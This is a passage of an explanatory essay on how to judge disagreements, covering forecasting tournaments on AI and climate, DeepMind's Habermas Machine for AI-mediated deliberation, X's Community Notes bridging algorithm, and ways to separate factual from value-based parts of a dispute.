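The experts gave each of the four outcomes between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. All four outcomes reflect the same surprise, that language models improved faster than people expected, so the fair ratio in the experts' favour is probably much closer to that of a single question. Multiplying the four ratios would give about 65 to 1, but that treats the results as independent.

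The experts did worse on climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation. So a reader in 2022 with a near-term question would have done better to combine the forecasts than to side with one group.

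The check was less useful for the long-term question, because people's accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with their views on the risks by 2100. Their accuracy therefore gives a reader little reason to trust one camp over the other. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030, but answering those correctly may not make someone a good judge of the risks by 2100.

The comparison scored only the forecasters. FRI could also test readers by showing the forecasters' written reasons to only some of them and scoring everyone's predictions once the outcomes are known.

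### When acceptance is the point

People sometimes argue because they have to act together. Two neighbours who share a wall need a repair plan that both will pay for, and a truce works only if both armies keep it. Even if a neutral observer judges the wall or the war accurately, the two sides still have to agree. Accuracy may also be impossible to measure on questions of value, since there may be no fact that makes one answer correct.

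Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, give the example of kidney transplants in the United States. In the early 2000s, the allocation system took account of how long a patient had waited and how many years of life a transplant would probably add. Critics asked whether this was unfair to older people and ignored urgent need. After a 20-year process with many rounds of public consultation, a new formula weighed ten factors, and doctors and patient groups widely praised it. Medical records can show how long patients live after a transplant, but not how much an extra year for a young patient should count against the urgent need of an old one. Somebody has to decide that, and patients have good reason to want a decision that the people affected can accept.

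Google DeepMind built an AI mediator, the Habermas Machine, to make such agreements faster. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments that tested it with 5,734 people in Britain.

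In a typical session, about five people each write a private paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements. A second model predicts how each person would rank them, and the software uses the predicted rankings to simulate an election. The participants then rank the leading drafts themselves, criticise the winner, and rank a set of revised statements. They never talk to one another, and the process takes about 15 minutes per question.

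The main measure was endorsement. Participants preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators were ordinary participants with some training and the promise of a bonus, so the result doesn't show that the machine can outperform professionals. Participants also preferred the revised statements to the first versions about two-thirds of the time.

The researchers measured division by subtracting the smaller side's share of a group from the larger side's. A group split four to one scores 60 points (80 minus 20), and a unanimous group scores 100. Scores rose by about eight points on average, and in one set of groups the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. When people only read and rated one another's opinions, division did not change. Groups also converged when they preferred the human mediator's statement, so the mediation itself seems to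 have mattered more than whether a machine provided it.

These measure participant agreement, which is reasonable for a question of value. When facts matter too, the Habermas Machine doesn't check them, and Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that ill-informed opinions can lead to an ill-informed statement. Their online citizens' assembly of 200 people left out the expert testimony such assemblies usually include. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter Britain rose from 39% to 51%. Whether people should welcome that change depends partly on values and partly on what the participants believed about asylum, and the experiment did not score those beliefs.

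The researchers did have 155 people who had taken no part in the discussions rate the statements. These raters found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view than the human mediators'. Their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements were fair summaries or included the minority's view. The raters were neutral observers, but they judged the writing and did not answer the disputed questions.

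A mediator that seeks endorsement may also produce statements too vague to disagree with. Tessler and colleagues saw little sign of this in small groups but warned in 2026 that it could happen in large ones. Researchers could test for it by showing outside observers the final statement and asking which of several specific policies the group would accept, with the group's own votes as the answer key. If the observers did no better than guessing, the group would have agreed on very little.

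Another criticism is that agreement is the wrong target even for discussions about values. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that Habermas never wanted people to steer discussion towards consensus, and that software built to maximise consensus may conflict with deliberation. This criticism matters most when the group does not have to decide yet. People still exploring what the voting age should be, for example, may learn more from a clear account of why they differ than from a statement they all accept.

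### Notes that need approval from both sides

The social network X uses agreement to decide whether to publish a correction. In its Community Notes programme, volunteers write short notes on posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes. X shows a note to the public only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

Suppose 80 left-leaning and 20 right-leaning people rate two notes. The first note appeals to 90% of the left and 10% of the right, and the second to 70% of each. A simple vote favours the first, by 74 to 70. X's software instead estimates how much of a note's support comes from raters' viewpoints and removes that part. In this example, the first note scores about 0.5 and the second about 0.7, as if the two camps were the same size. (The real system has no list of who is on which side and works this out from past ratings.)

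In *Birdwatch*, Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) studied Community Notes when it was still a pilot of that name. They recognised that people might find a note helpful just because it fitted what they already believed, so they measured separately whether notes informed readers. They randomly assigned Twitter users to see posts with or without a note, then asked whether the users agreed with the post's main claims. Notes selected by the software reduced agreement with potentially misleading claims about as much as professional fact-checks had in other research. The experiment used observers to test a tool based on agreement, though the researchers worked for Twitter. Like the experiments on rebutting science denial, it would be more complete if it included false corrections of true posts.

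The published notes seem to be reliable, at least on vaccines. CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say* describes a study in which reviewers, including a virologist and an infectious-disease doctor, checked 205 randomly chosen notes about COVID-19 vaccines. They judged 97% of the notes entirely accurate and 0.5% inaccurate, according to ASCP's *Community Notes On X Debunk COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation, Study Finds* (2024). Much as in sandwiching, lay people chose which notes to publish and experts checked them afterwards. Experts largely agree on this subject, and the result might be worse on immigration or tax.

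*Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) reports that X publishes 9% of notes, on average 26 hours after the post, when most people who will see the post have already seen it. Meta, which adopted X's method, publishes 6%. The accuracy of published notes is therefore an incomplete measure of how well the system works. Suppose volunteers write 1,000 notes, 600 of them accurate, and the platform publishes 90, of which 87 are accurate. Nearly all the published notes are accurate, but readers never see the other 513 accurate notes.

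Some of these notes fail because too few people rate them. The software in effect adds about nine imaginary ratings of zero to every note, so that a few enthusiastic friends can't get one published. A note with 10 ratings needs an average of about 0.76 by Laprevotte's formula, adjusted for the raters' viewpoints and generosity, while a note with 100 ratings needs only 0.44. Laprevotte examined about 530,000 unpublished notes that had passed every other check in a reconstruction of X's main scoring model. About a third would have qualified with enough additional ratings like those they already had.

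Other notes fail because the raters disagree. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) found that X's volunteers divide along a second line besides left and right, and they interpret it as trust in institutions. Among heavily rated notes that caused little political division, X published 71.5% of those that also caused little division along the second line, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most. Some of the unpublished notes may have been worse, but people who distrust a public health agency may also reject a correct note because it cites that agency. *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025) warns that the rule can block fact-checks of politically sensitive claims even when the evidence is clear.

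Agreement between opponents is a fairly good reason to trust a note, but it works badly as a requirement for every correction. Readers can infer very little about a post from the absence of a note. *Fact-check?* (2026) reports that among posts users wanted verified, inaccurate ones received published notes more often than accurate ones in every topic. But few posts had a note, with the share ranging from 1.9% in sports to 5.1% in technology.

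### Disputes about weights

Even if real disputes are about how to weigh things rather than about facts, as Scott Alexander objects, most have several parts, and an answer key may be able to score some of them. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, sorts arguments about AI risk into premises about definitions, facts, causes and morals. The dispute over Diablo Canyon can be divided in a similar way.

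| Part of the dispute | Example | How to score a reader |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Does "clean energy" include nuclear power? | Ask what each side means by the term |
| Present fact | How much of the state's electricity does the plant supply? | Check official records |
| Forecast | Will emissions rise after the closure? | Wait for the figures |
| Weight given to evidence | Should people trust official demand forecasts or recent trends? | Compare how well each has predicted demand before |
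| Weight given to outcomes | How much accident risk is worth accepting for lower emissions? | No answer key |

The objection sounds stronger than it is because the word "weights" covers both of the last two rows. How far to trust a type of evidence is partly a factual question, because some types predict better than others. FRI's sceptics expected slow change, and its concerned group trusted theory more. The resolved questions gave some support to each side. Formulas that assumed no change or a steady trend did as well as the experts overall, but AI improved faster than either group expected. A forecast about 2100 has few past cases to compare it with, so a reader has to rely much more on judgement.

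There is no answer key for how much weight to give each outcome, but an evaluator can still check whether readers' decisions fit their own values. Suppose a reader would pay $50 to prevent a tonne of carbon dioxide and $100 million a year to eliminate the plant's accident risk, and cares about nothing else. If closing the plant would add 3 million tonnes a year, avoiding those emissions is worth $150 million a year to the reader, who should want the plant to stay open. If closing it would add only 1 million tonnes, they should want it to close. A debate that corrected the reader's estimate from 1 million tonnes to 3 million would reverse their decision without changing their values. An evaluator could first ask a hundred readers for their values, then use the known emissions figures to work out which decision fits each reader's values, and count how many readers chose the decision that fit.

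Few people have such exact values, and asking for a dollar figure may lead them to make one up. Readers may also change their values during the debate. A reader who hears from a family forced from home by a nuclear accident might raise the value of avoiding that risk from $100 million to $300 million. The reader may have understood for the first time what an accident would mean, or one vivid story may have swayed them more than it should. The evaluator could ask again a month later, after the reader has heard an equally vivid story from the other side. If the figure falls back to $100 million, the first story probably had too much influence. If it stays at $300 million, the evaluator has no grounds for calling the new value a mistake.
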